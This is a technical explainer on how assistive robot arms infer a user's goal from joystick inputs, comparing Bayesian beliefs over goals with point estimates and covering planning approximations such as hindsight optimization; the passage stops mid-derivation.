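# Goal Uncertainty in Assistive Robots: Keeping a Probability Distribution or Committing to One Goal

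## How a robot infers what its user wants

An assistive robot arm is a motorised arm, often fixed to a wheelchair, that helps a person with limited use of their own arms pick up a cup, open a cupboard or eat a meal. Users traditionally steer it with a joystick. Suppose the table in front of the arm holds a mug on the left and a pill bottle on the right, and the user pushes the stick forward. The robot has to infer which object the user wants from the joystick movements alone, but a forward push brings its hand closer to both.

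*Intention Reasoning for User Action Sequences*, a study of wheelchair-mounted arms, reports that the frequent limb movements of joystick control cause both physical and psychological strain. A joystick also has fewer directions of movement than a robot arm. In a feeding experiment in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017), users had a two-dimensional joystick and had to switch among three modes, each controlling a different subset of the arm's movements.

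The user could tell the robot the goal, by voice or on a screen. That may well be enough with two objects on a table, but not when the possible goals form a continuum, such as where exactly to set down a cup or how large to cut a bite of food (the latter an example from Javdani and colleagues). Even when the user can put the goal into words, having to specify each one can add to their mental load, as Jain and Argall (2018) point out in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*. A designer also can't list every possible goal in advance. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a hand that has just picked up a sponge. Cleaning the plate is now a likely goal, putting the sponge in the microwave is a possible one, and the list will change again with the next object.

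The alternative is to infer the goal from the user's steering. In shared autonomy, the user and the robot control the movement together: the user pushes a joystick, software estimates the user's probable goal from those inputs, and the robot adds its own motion. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* calls this the dominant control paradigm in assistive robotics and says that more automation makes tasks succeed more often but weakens users' sense that the movement is theirs.

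A goal is what the user wants to bring about. In this section it is an object to reach, though a goal can also have ordered steps or take the form of a sentence. A reward function is a rule that scores outcomes or actions by how well they serve the user. A goal is a simple reward function, such as one that gives a high score when the mug is in the hand and zero otherwise. Researchers who work on robot arms usually use a cost instead, which is the reward with its sign reversed. The state is the situation at a given moment, here mainly the position of the hand, and an action is whatever the user or the robot does to change it. The cost-to-go is the total cost expected from the present state until the hand reaches the goal.

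The robot's belief is its probability distribution over the user's possible goals, given what it has observed. The hypothesis set contains every goal that has a nonzero probability under this belief. A point estimate is a single goal or reward function that replaces the whole belief. The most common point estimate is the most likely goal, also called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate.

### Planning in reverse

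Ordinary planning finds efficient actions for a given goal, while inverse planning works backward from a person's actions to the goal that would make them sensible. It relies on the assumption that people tend to choose actions that are good for their goal. The robot's model has to allow for mistakes, because if it had users always choosing the single best action, one slip of the hand would permanently rule out the true goal. But if it had them choosing at random, their actions would carry no information about the goal.

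Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed this as an account of how people infer one another's goals, and tested it with animations. Sixteen participants watched a dot, described to them as an alien, cross a grid of 17 by 9 squares towards one of three marked goals. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. A wall stood in the dot's way, sometimes solid and sometimes with a gap. When the dot walked around a wall that had a gap, participants rated the goal straight through the gap as less likely, since an alien heading there would have taken the short cut. The same path around a solid wall did not count against that goal.

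A model in which the dot has one fixed goal correlated with participants' average ratings at 0.82. Letting the goal change occasionally raised the correlation to 0.97, but a simple rule based only on the dot's latest move reached 0.96, so the fuller model added very little on most of the animations. It did better when the latest move was ambiguous but the earlier path was not, because participants kept favouring the goal suggested by the earlier path, which the simple rule ignores. These results from observers watching dots in mazes make inverse planning plausible as a way of interpreting behaviour, but they are not evidence that a person with a motor impairment, operating a joystick through three modes, chooses inputs as the model assumes.

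### From costs to probabilities

To compute a belief the robot needs a likelihood, meaning how probable an observed action would be if the user had a given goal. Write u for the user's input, and Q_g(u) for the cost of making that input and then carrying on as well as possible to goal g. The standard form is

P(u | g) ∝ exp(−beta × Q_g(u))

where ∝ means "is proportional to". To turn these weights into probabilities, divide each one by the sum of the weights of all the inputs the user could have made. Every extra unit of cost multiplies an input's probability by exp(−beta).

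Beta, the rationality coefficient, sets how reliably the modeled user chooses good actions for their goal. At zero, all inputs are equally probable whatever the goal. As beta grows, nearly all the probability moves to the best input. Jain and Argall list awkward interfaces, cognitive or physical impairments, obstacles and distraction as reasons real users fall short of the best input. Researchers call a user who fits the formula Boltzmann-rational, and they still use the model. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, for example, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) score each input by how much closer it brings the hand to the goal, minus a penalty for the effort of pushing, and put that score in the exponent.

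One reason to use an exponential, rather than some other curve that falls as cost rises, comes from maximum-entropy inverse optimal control. Inverse optimal control infers, from a person's behaviour, the costs that the person is trying to keep low. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applied it to the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The drivers' trips can be summarised by averages, such as the miles of interstate and the number of hard left turns per trip. Many probability distributions over routes match those averages, but most of them also favour particular routes without support from the data. The principle of maximum entropy selects the most spread-out distribution that matches the averages. In that distribution, the probability of a route falls exponentially with its total cost.

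This model applies the exponential to whole routes, whereas the formula above applies it to one input at a time. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch and then fork. If the exponential applies to whole routes, each route gets a third of the probability. If it applies to one choice at a time, each of the two initial turnings gets half, and the two routes that share a stretch split its half, so the routes get 50, 25 and 25 per cent. The whole-route model avoids this by replacing the usual cost-to-go with a "soft" one, −log Σ exp(−cost), summed over all the ways of continuing. The soft cost is lower by log 2 when two equal routes are still open than when only one is, which restores the equal thirds.

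This correction improved predictions slightly on the taxi data. The whole-route model's most likely path matched the driver's actual path for 78.8% of the distance, compared with 77.3% for the choice-by-choice model. The difference is even smaller for robot arms. Javdani and colleagues start from the maximum-entropy model, but find the soft costs too slow to compute for continuous motion and replace them with ordinary costs-to-go. This brings back the formula above, with beta absorbed into the scale of the costs.

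In the same work, Ziebart and colleagues also used Bayes' rule to compute a probability for each of five destinations across the city from the first part of a taxi trip. A partial route heading west is a very inefficient way to reach anywhere in the east, so the eastern destinations lose nearly all their probability, and the split between the two that remain depends largely on the prior. Inferring the goal of an arm that moves towards a mug is the same problem on a smaller scale.

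### The update, one push at a time

Bayes' rule turns the likelihood into a belief. The robot starts from a prior, which might give every object on the table the same probability. After each input it does three things:

1. For every goal in the hypothesis set, it computes how probable that input would be if the user had that goal.
2. It multiplies each goal's current probability by the result.
3. It divides all the products by their sum, so that they again add up to one.

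The new belief becomes the prior for the next input. Fu and colleagues describe the same calculation as a particle filter, a standard method for tracking something hidden, in which each "particle" is a candidate goal and its weight is that goal's probability.

In the example of the mug and the pill bottle, the two goals are L and R. The user has three inputs, left, forward and right, which cost 0, 1 and 2 if the goal is L, and 2, 1 and 0 if it is R. A cost of zero means only that no other input is better, because adding the same amount to all three costs for a goal would cancel out in the division. The prior is 50/50.

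With beta = 1, the weights of the three inputs under L are exp(0) = 1, exp(−1) = 0.37 and exp(−2) = 0.14. Dividing each weight by their sum, about 1.50, gives the probability that a user who wants the mug pushes left (0.67), forward (0.24) or right (0.09). Under R, the probabilities for left and right are swapped.

| Input | Probability if the goal is L (beta = 1) | Probability if the goal is R (beta = 1) | Belief in L afterwards (beta = 1) | Belief in L afterwards (beta = 0.2) |
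|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Forward | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Right | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.40 |

One push left raises the belief in L from 0.50 to 0.67 / (0.67 + 0.09) = 0.88. A second push left, with the costs unchanged, raises it to 0.98. A push forward does not change the belief, because it is an equally good input for both goals.

A quicker way to update the belief is to multiply the odds of L against R by exp(beta × (the input's cost under R − its cost under L)) for each input, which works because the costs here are mirror images. For a push left with beta = 1, that factor is exp(2), about 7.4. With beta = 0.2 it is exp(0.4), about 1.5, so the same push raises the belief in L only to 0.60, and the user must push left five times before it reaches 0.88. Beta therefore determines how much steering the robot needs before it clearly favours one goal,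 and a badly chosen value causes errors, discussed later.

The prior matters too. If the robot had started at 10/90, perhaps because this user nearly always reaches for the pills at this hour, one push left with beta = 1 would raise L only to 0.45, and the bottle would still be the more likely goal.

### What the update needs on a real arm

The three costs in the example were made up. For a real arm, a designer has to supply them, and the choices are often rough. *TASC* (2025) describes a shared-control system for tasks where one object acts on another. The system keeps the maximum-entropy likelihood and uses the straight-line distance from the hand to the object as its cost. Javdani and colleagues use a cost per step that is constant far from the object and decreases as the hand gets close, because they noticed that users hurry across open space and slow down to line up the grasp. They wrote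 this function by hand and say it is "by no means the best cost function". Jain and Argall compare the direction of the user's push with the direction in which an automatic controller would move towards the same object. In all these systems, Q_g(u) is a convenient substitute for the true cost of the rest of the task.

Designers also have to choose a value for beta. Jain and Argall fitted it to data from a pilot experiment and got 0.045. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) reports a value of 10, fitted to 1,968 cursor movements with known goals. Without the cost functions, these values don't show which group of users was more rational, because beta multiplies a cost and its size depends on the units of that cost. Doubling every cost and halving beta, for example, leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

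On another 194 cursor movements, the fitted model in that study identified the right goal 74.6% of the time after a quarter of the path, 91.2% after half and 98.7% after three quarters. These figures are good for a cursor, and they show that the uncertainty occurs mostly at the start, when the user still has most of the work to do.

The simple update works poorly when users change their minds. If the user in the example pushes left ten times and then decides on the bottle, it takes ten pushes right to bring the belief back to 50/50 with beta = 1. Jain and Argall address this by adding a small probability, 0.1 in their implementation, that the goal has changed since the last step. Before each multiplication, the robot moves a tenth of every goal's probability to the other goals. In the example, ten pushes left still leave L at 0.98, but a single push right now brings it down to 0.51. The drawback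 is that old evidence fades. The same refinement raised the fit in the maze experiment from 0.82 to 0.97. Javdani and colleagues don't use it and treat the goal as fixed for the length of a task.

Many methods infer the goal from the path the hand has taken, but once the robot starts to help, that path is partly the robot's own doing. If the robot has been moving the hand towards the mug, counting that movement as evidence makes it more confident that the user wants the mug, even without any input from the user. Javdani and colleagues avoid this loop by updating on the user's inputs alone. *TASC* instead infers the goal from how the user moves the hand through space and assists only with the hand's rotation, so the assistance does not affect the evidence.

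Besides the user's joystick commands, Jain and Argall use the robot hand's distance from each object as evidence of the goal. They multiply the two likelihoods, which is valid if the two kinds of evidence are independent given the goal. The two are probably not quite independent, since the user's commands bring the hand near an object. In their tests, where able-bodied novices steered an arm by joystick, the combined method inferred goals better than existing methods.

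Hoffman, Bhattacharjee and Nikolaidis (2023), in *Inferring Human Intent and Predicting Human Action in Human–Robot Collaboration*, review a selection of work on human–robot collaboration, most of it from the preceding three years, and find that Bayesian inference of this kind is a common method. They like that its numbers are easy to interpret, but criticise how heavily the result depends on the designer's modelling choices and on the prior. Neural networks that learn to map behaviour directly to goals need fewer explicit assumptions, but they need a lot of data about people, which is hard to collect for something as specialised as an assistive arm.

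### From a belief to a movement

A belief moves nothing by itself. Something has to turn it into a command for the motors, and designers disagree about how.

Assistive robots commonly help with the most likely goal and give more help when they are more confident. Jain and Argall measure confidence as the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely goals. The robot gives no help when the gap is below 0.30. Above 0.90, it gives its maximum help, which makes up 70% of the final command, with the user's input making up the rest. In the joystick example with beta = 1, one push left produces a gap of 0.76 and therefore partial help, and a second push brings maximum help. With beta = 0.2, the first push produces a gap of only 0.20, so the user gets no help. The robot withholds help at low confidence because, as Jain and Argall note, help towards the wrong object can be worse than none.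 *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) describes a similar system, which identifies the most likely object and shifts control between the user and the machine according to the entropy of the belief (a measure of how evenly the probability is spread).

Other designs never pick a single goal. The system in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) computes the motion the robot would make for each goal, then averages those motions, weighting each by the probability of its goal.

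A robot that waits until it is confident of one goal can spend most of a task waiting. In the feeding experiment of Javdani and colleagues, such a robot took 29.4 seconds on average to become confident, and helped for only 31% of the time. Acting earlier risks pursuing the wrong goal. After one push left with beta = 0.2, the belief is 60/40 in favor of the mug, so if the belief is accurate, a robot that sets off for the mug will be heading for the wrong object four times in ten. A robot that keeps both probabilities can look for a movement that is useful for either object, though there may not be one. The designer therefore has to choose whether the robot acts on the whole belief or only on its best guess.

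## What different point estimates throw away

A robot can act on its best guess in three ways. It can commit to the most likely goal, however low that goal's probability. It can hold back until its confidence in the most likely goal passes a threshold, then commit (predict-then-act). Or it can average the candidate reward functions, weighted by their probabilities, and plan as if the result were the user's real reward function. All three are point estimates, but they lose different information, and some of the best arguments against point estimates apply only to using the most likely goal.

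### Breakfast

A kitchen robot starts making its user's morning drink before the user has asked for one. Based on past mornings, it estimates a probability of 0.40 for tea, 0.35 for coffee and 0.25 for juice. The penalty is 0 for making the right drink and 10 for making a wrong one. The robot can also just boil water. The penalty for that is 2 if the user wants tea or coffee, because someone still has to make the drink, and 4 if the user wants juice, because the boiled water is also wasted.

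| Action | Cost if the goal is tea (0.40) | Cost if the goal is coffee (0.35) | Cost if the goal is juice (0.25) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make tea | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.0 |
| Make coffee | 10 | 0 | 10 | 6.5 |
| Pour juice | 10 | 10 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Boil water | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |

Boiling water has by far the lowest expected cost, 0.40 × 2 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.5, but it is not the best action for any single goal. A robot that first picks a goal and then takes the best action for that goal will therefore never boil water.

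If the robot couldn't boil water as a compromise and every error carried the same loss of 10, the most likely goal would be the right choice. Committing to a goal with probability p has an expected loss of 10 × (1 − p), which is lowest for the goal with the highest p. If some errors are worse than others or a compromise is available, the most likely goal may be the wrong choice.

The most likely goal also depends on how finely the designer divides the hypothesis set. Suppose the list has separate entries for black tea and green tea, at 0.20 each. Coffee, at 0.35, is now the most likely goal, and a robot that commits to it makes coffee. But splitting the tea entry doesn't change what the user probably wants, and if a tea drinker would accept either kind, making tea still has an expected cost of 6.0, compared with 6.5 for coffee.

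### An unlikely allergy

In the breakfast example the robot loses a compromise. It can lose more when one of the less likely hypotheses is dangerous. Suppose the robot is adding milk, and using the nut milk that is already open saves 1 compared with ordinary milk if the user has no nut allergy. If the user does have one, it costs 100. At a 5% chance of allergy, the expected net cost of nut milk is

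0.05 × 100 − 0.95 × 1 = 4.05

so the robot should use ordinary milk. The most likely hypothesis, at 95%, is that the user has no allergy, and under that hypothesis nut milk is the better choice.

The two choices break even when 100p = 1 − p, where p is the chance of allergy. That gives p = 1/101, or just under 1%. A robot that acts on the most likely hypothesis keeps pouring nut milk until the chance of allergy reaches 50%, so it makes the wrong choice whenever that chance is between about 1% and 50%.

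### Holding back below a threshold

A confidence threshold helps in the breakfast example. The probabilities of tea and coffee differ by only 0.05, and Jain and Argall's robot begins to assist at a gap of 0.30, so a robot with their rule would do nothing. Suppose doing nothing has a cost of 3 whatever the goal, because the user then makes the drink. That is half the expected cost of making tea, but more than the 2.5 for boiling water.

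Some systems still help a little below the confidence threshold. In *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*, a robot with low confidence only resists the user's movements, and resists them more when they depart from the intent it has inferred. Above the threshold, it pulls the user's hand in the inferred direction. The resistance is a weaker form of help towards the robot's current estimate, whereas boiling water is a different kind of help.

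The confidence threshold fails altogether with the milk because it accounts for how probable an error is but not how much harm it would do. If the chance of allergy is 4%, the gap between the two hypotheses' probabilities is 0.92, above the 0.90 at which Jain and Argall's rule gives its maximum help. Under that rule, the robot would pour the milk, at an expected net loss of 3.04. Jain and Argall designed the rule for reaching towards objects, where errors are rarely serious.

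The right threshold depends on the losses. Making tea is better than doing nothing if 10 × (1 − p) is below 3, so the probability of tea must be above 0.70. For nut milk, the probability of "no allergy" must be above 100/101, about 0.99. Using 0.99 for every action would keep the robot idle on most mornings, but using 0.70 would be dangerous. A designer could work out a separate threshold for each action, but could just as well use the same losses and probabilities to compare the expected losses of all the actions directly, including compromises such as boiling water.

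### Why the mean reward does better

The last column of the breakfast table is a point estimate. Each entry is the average of an action's costs under the three goals, so the column is the mean cost function, or the mean reward with its sign reversed. A robot that kept only this column and threw away the three probabilities would boil water. In the milk example, with a 5% chance of allergy, the mean cost of pouring nut milk is 4.05, and a robot that plans with the mean would not pour it.

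For a single choice this is true by definition. It also holds for long sequences of actions, which takes a short proof. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave one for a robot that infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour. Let a policy π be a rule that fixes what the robot does in every state. Following π from a given start, the robot visits each state s some expected number of times, with later visits counting for less. Call that number w_π(s). The value of the policy under a reward function R is then

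V_π(R) = Σ_s w_π(s) × R(s).

Now average this over the belief, which gives each candidate R a probability P(R):

Σ_R P(R) × V_π(R) = Σ_s w_π(s) × Σ_R P(R) × R(s) = V_π(mean reward).

The left side is the reward the policy earns on average, given the robot's uncertainty. The right side is the reward it would earn if the mean reward were the true one. The two sides are equal for every policy, so the same policy maximises both.

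The step in the middle works because w_π(s) is the same for every R. This holds only if the robot learns nothing about R along the way that would change what it does, and the world responds to the robot in the same way whatever R is. Shared control often violates the second condition, because the user is part of the robot's world and pushes the joystick differently for different goals. The breakfast table example avoids this problem because each cost already includes whatever the user does afterwards.

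Ramachandran and Amir's theorem is meant to cover somewhat more than this. They define a policy's loss from each starting state as how far it falls short of the best policy for the true reward, and they claim that planning with the mean reward minimises the expected loss under any of a family of ways to combine those losses. Their proof works if the losses are added up, which is all the equivalence above needs. It fails if, say, only the largest loss counts, because a policy can then do better by having its failures from different starting states occur under the same reward function.

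Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) make the same observation in an appendix to *Inverse Reward Design*. Their method treats the reward function a designer wrote down as evidence of what the designer meant, and produces a belief over reward functions. They say that maximising expected reward under that belief "will ignore the reward uncertainty we have worked so hard to achieve", so they plan for bad cases instead. This is slightly too strong, because the mean does respond to the probabilities. Raising the chance of allergy from 0.5% to 5%, for example, reverses the choice of milk. But the mean doesn't show how widely the candidate rewards are spread around it.

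Averaging rewards is also different from averaging actions. A robot that averaged the three drinks would serve a cup of 40% tea, 35% coffee and 25% juice, which has a cost of 10 under every goal. Averaging motions, as the guidance-field system does, is more sensible, because a motion halfway between two good ones is often fairly good for both. If the cost under each goal grows with the squared distance from the ideal motion, the average motion minimises mean cost. But if a post stands between the two objects, the average motion might hit it.

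### Problems with the mean

Planning with the mean requires the costs for different goals to be on a common scale. If the costs for juice were written in units a tenth the size, every number in the juice column would be ten times larger. Tea would still be the most likely goal, but the expected cost would be 11.5 for boiling water and 7.5 for pouring juice, so a robot that plans with the mean would pour juice, even though juice has a probability of only 0.25. Adding a constant to the whole juice column would not change the robot's choice, since it raises every action's expected cost equally. Costs in seconds or centimetres are easy to compare across goals, but it is much less clear how to compare a cold cup of coffee with a missed dose of medicine.

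Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the most likely reward function is a better point estimate than the mean. Their example is a chain of five states with a reward of 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and zero in between. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always returns to the left end. The best policy is to try to move right from every state, and the demonstrations show this policy. The learner is given the zero rewards in the middle and has to infer the two at the ends. Even with a prior centred on the true values, the best policy for the mean reward chooses to stay at the left end when it is there, which contradicts the demonstrations. With a uniform prior, the policy for the mean reward is wrong in two states. The most likely reward function gives the right policy with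 both priors.

Choi and Kim's explanation is that the mean averages over every reward function with nonzero probability, including the many that are inconsistent with what the expert did. Ramachandran and Amir had argued for the mean, which minimises the expected squared error in the estimated reward. The belief in these problems typically has several peaks, and they consider the highest peak less representative than the mean.

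Choi and Kim also compared the two estimates on simulated grids, using the same likelihood for both. The policy from the most likely reward function lost less value in seven of eight comparisons, in one case 0.16 compared with 2.21. In the eighth, the policy from the mean reward function lost less, 0.35 compared with 1.63.

These results are consistent with the proof that planning with the mean does best on average *if the belief is accurate*. The demonstrators in these experiments always chose the best action, but the Boltzmann likelihood allows for mistakes, so the belief kept some probability on reward functions that the demonstrations should have ruled out. The mean also had to be estimated by random sampling, which may have been inaccurate on the larger problems. The results are a fair reason to distrust the mean when the model of the user is wrong or the computation is imprecise. They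 don't justify planning for the most likely goal in the breakfast example, where a robot with an accurate belief would still make tea.

### What the whole belief adds to its mean

The proof that the mean is enough to choose the best action assumed that the robot learns nothing further and that only the average result matters. When either assumption fails, the whole belief becomes useful.

A robot that plans with the mean ignores what it could learn later. Suppose that in a minute the user will take a tea bag, the coffee or a glass from the cupboard, and that waiting until then has a cost of 1. A robot that plans with its belief can work out that after waiting it will know the goal and make the right drink at no further cost, for a total of 1. A robot that plans with the mean assumes that the last column of the table will stay the same after the wait. The lowest entry in that column is 2.5,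 so it calculates a total of 3.5 for waiting. It therefore boils water at once, at an average cost of 2.5.

The proof fails here because the robot's later actions now depend on the goal. If the robot knows the goal, it can choose the lowest-cost action for each column of the table, for an average cost of 0. If it doesn't, it has to choose one row for all the columns, and the best row has an average cost of 2.5. Information about the goal could therefore lower the average cost by at most 2.5 in this example. A robot can use the same calculation, covered later, to decide whether to ask a question.

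A robot could recompute the mean after every observation, and many robots that did so would behave sensibly. But to recompute it, the robot needs its belief, because Bayes' rule updates the separate probabilities, and these can't be recovered from average costs alone. A robot can therefore act on the mean at a given moment and still keep its belief, and it usually has to. A predict-then-act robot, which does nothing until it is confident, would wait for the user to reach the cupboard and so do as well here as one that plans with its whole belief. It does well because the evidence arrives quickly, and it would keep waiting without helping if the user stayed in bed.

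The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on michaelcohen's forum post *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* (2023), agreed that a distribution over reward functions matters only while there is still information to gain. This is true for a robot that maximises expected reward, but not for a risk-averse one.

If the chance of allergy in the milk example drops to 0.5%, nut milk has a positive expected benefit of 0.995 × 1 − 0.005 × 100 = 0.495, so a robot that plans with the mean pours it. A cautious robot might look at the worst 1% of cases. The user is allergic in half of those, so the average cost is 49.5, compared with 0 for ordinary milk. The mean doesn't reflect this risk, because a certain benefit of 0.495 would have the same mean.

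Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, build a planner on this idea. The average over the worst outcomes is called the conditional value at risk, and their planner maximises

λ × (expected reward) + (1 − λ) × (average reward in the worst cases)

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the average counts. With λ = 1 the planner is back to using the mean reward. For the milk at 0.5%, giving the worst cases a weight of just 1% is enough to make the two choices almost exactly equal, and any more tips the robot towards ordinary milk.

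One of their tests concerns a factory machine that ages through four stages. Replacing parts is expensive. Doing nothing is cheap on average but has a small chance of being very costly, and the possible damage grows as the machine ages. They drew 2,000 reward functions from the belief and computed the best policy for several values of λ. The policy for the mean reward never replaced parts. The policy that considered only the worst 1% of cases always replaced parts in the oldest stage and sometimes in the two stages before it. Policies in between gave up a little average reward for a much smaller chance of very high costs.

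It is debatable whether a robot should be risk-averse at all. If the cost of 100 already accounts for all the harm of an allergic reaction, giving extra weight to the bad cases counts that harm twice. But the designer's estimates of the cost (100) and the chance (0.5%) are guesses, and each could easily be off by a factor of ten. Caution about the worst cases therefore gives some protection against the designer's errors, though not against dangers missing from the hypothesis set. Caution can also go too far, as in Brown and colleagues' example of a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway.

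In *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) extend the method to continuous movements, which a robot arm would need. They note that researchers often compute a whole belief over reward functions and then plan with only its mean or its most likely member. Their method scores the same trial runs under every candidate reward function. This takes more computation but no extra trials, which are often the bottleneck in training.

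### When the most likely goal is enough

A designer can often save the effort, most simply when one goal is nearly certain and wrongly acting on it would not be grave. Suppose the most likely goal has probability p, and acting on it when it is wrong leads to a loss at most L greater than any other action would. Committing to that goal then adds at most (1 − p) × L to the average loss of the best possible choice, because no other action does better when the most likely goal is the true one. With tea at 0.98 and L = 10, that is at most 0.2. For the milk, "no allergy" has probability 0.95, but with L = 100 the limit is 5, five times the loss the robot could avoid by pouring nut milk, so high confidence is not reassuring without a limit on the possible damage.

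The belief also doesn't matter when one action is best for every goal. If all three drinks go in the same mug, the robot can fetch the mug without knowing which drink the user wants. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* has a theorem about this for a robot that chooses how strongly to assist. The expected loss grows with the squared difference between the best level of assistance for each goal and the best level given the belief, so it is zero if every goal calls for the same level.

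The printed formula for this loss compares acting on the belief with knowing the goal, but the paper presents the loss as the disadvantage of committing to the most likely goal. Suppose the best levels for three goals are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and that straying from the best level is equally bad for each goal. The best level given the belief is the average, 0.5, which is also the best level for the most likely goal. Committing to that goal is therefore no worse than acting on the belief, but the formula still gives a positive number.

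Some distributions over outcomes express no uncertainty about what the user wants. Conkey and Hermans (2020), in *Planning under Uncertainty to Goal Distributions*, describe goals as probability distributions over the states in which the robot might end up. A single target point is a distribution with no spread. A uniform distribution over part of a table can mean that the user is happy with a cup anywhere in that area, so the robot can pick any point in it without loss. It can also mean that the user has one particular spot in mind and the robot doesn't know which, in which case picking a point may well be a mistake. Because the distribution is identical in both cases, a designer has to keep track of which meaning applies.

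Acting on the most likely goal is also good enough when errors do little harm and are easy to reverse. Brown and colleagues contrast a self-driving car that detects an unfamiliar object on the road with a robot vacuum that encounters an unfamiliar pattern on the floor. The car should slow down or change lanes, while the vacuum needs much less caution.

A home robot in *Goal Estimation-based Adaptive Shared Control for Brain-Machine Interfaces Remote Robot Navigation* (Muraoka, Aoki and colleagues, 2024) works on this principle. The user steers it from room to room with a simulated brain-machine interface, which accepts one command per second and, in some conditions, transmits up to 30% of them incorrectly. The system computes a probability for every position the robot could reach, keeps those with nearly the highest probability, and takes the one closest to the robot as the goal. In simulation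 and in trials with ten participants, the robot hit fewer obstacles with this assistance than without it. Muraoka and colleagues didn't test a version that acted on the whole distribution, which might have done better still. But the system estimates the goal again after each command, so a wrong guess can send the robot the wrong way for as little as a second.

How easily a robot arm's errors can be corrected depends on who has to correct them. The motors can reverse a movement of a few centimetres towards the wrong object almost instantly, but a user who has to switch between three joystick modes to bring the hand back may need quite a lot of time and effort.

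## Helping with several goals at once

When a mug and a pill bottle are both ahead of the robot's hand, moving the hand forward helps the user reach either one. To find such movements by itself, a robot needs a way to score every possible movement against its entire probability distribution over the user's goals.

### A task with one hidden part

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a model of sequential choice in which something relevant is hidden. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) uses one for robot arms, with the user's goal g as the only hidden part. At every step, the robot knows the position x of its hand and observes the user's input u. It then chooses a movement a, which changes x but not g. The robot uses the user's next input to update its belief about g with Bayes' rule. Each step has a penalty that depends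 on x, g, u and a, and the robot tries to minimize the expected total.

Javdani and colleagues penalise the robot for departing from the user's command, because earlier work suggested that users like to stay in control. The penalty is the squared difference between the movement the user commanded and the one the robot makes. It therefore depends on the user's input, which is the observation in their POMDP, whereas penalties in an ordinary POMDP don't depend on the observation.

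An exact solution specifies the best movement for every belief the robot might hold. The belief depends on the whole sequence of inputs so far. Even with only three possible inputs per step, 20 steps allow about 3.5 billion sequences, and a real joystick has a continuous range of inputs.

### Why exact solutions are out of reach

A cleverer algorithm might avoid going through all those sequences, but probably not in every case. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) proved that choosing the best assistance for a user with a hidden goal is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. The PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them, and finding one would prove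 that P = NP.

The proof turns a logic puzzle into an assistance task. The puzzle is a formula made of several clauses, and the user and the robot take turns setting its variables to true or false. The user's hidden goal is one of the clauses, and the robot scores a point if that clause is true at the end. The user sets variables at random, which reveals nothing about the goal. The robot can therefore be sure of scoring only if it can make every clause true whatever the user does, and deciding whether it can is a known PSPACE-complete problem. The result holds even though every move has a completely predictable effect.

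Fern and colleagues call such tasks "quite pathological", because real users' actions usually reveal something about their goals. They therefore studied a much more forgiving model, which Fern and Tadepalli had introduced in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (2010). One example is a robot doorman that opens a door just before the user moves. If that door suits the user, they walk through it and the robot scores a point. Otherwise, they take another door and lose nothing. Even in this model, finding the best policy is PSPACE-complete if the surroundings can change at random.

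But a greedy policy does well in this model. It opens the door that suits the largest share of the goals that are still possible, without planning further ahead. Whenever the user ignores the open door, the robot can rule out at least half of the remaining probability. If the door suited half or more of it, the robot can exclude all those goals. If the door suited less than half, the door the user took instead also suited less than half, because the robot had picked the door with the largest share. If the user is equally likely to be heading for any of eight rooms, three mistakes are therefore enough to narrow them down to one. For a goal with prior probability P(g), the number of mistakes is at most −log₂ P(g). The policy's regret, which is its shortfall compared with an assistant that knows the goal, is on average no more than the entropy of the prior.

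This guarantee doesn't carry over to a robot arm, because moving the hand towards the wrong object loses time, whereas opening the wrong door has no penalty. The proof also assumes that users never take a door that is wrong for their goal. A Boltzmann-rational user sometimes does, so no action rules out a goal. Fern and colleagues have no comparable guarantee for their general model. Their experiments used approximations that look only a step or so ahead, and searching deeper helped slightly but took much more computation.

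### Hindsight optimization

Javdani and colleagues also used an approximation called hindsight optimization, or QMDP, in which the robot chooses its next movement as if it will learn the goal immediately afterwards.

To derive it, start with the exact cost of making movement a now and then continuing as well as possible. Write C_g for the cost of the next step if the goal is g, and L_g(plan) for the cost of everything after that step. A plan is a rule that chooses each later movement from what the robot has observed by then. The exact cost is

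E_g[C_g(x, u, a)] + min over plans of E_g[L_g(plan)]

where E_g is the average over goals, weighted by the belief. The minimum is the hard part, because a single plan has to serve all the goals. Hindsight optimization swaps the minimum and the average:

E_g[C_g(x, u, a)] + E_g[min over plans of L_g(plan)]

Now each goal has its own best plan. For a known goal, the cost of the next step plus the lowest possible cost of the rest is just the cost-to-go after movement a, written Q_g(x, u, a). The whole expression therefore becomes

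Q(b, u, a) = E_g[Q_g(x, u, a)]

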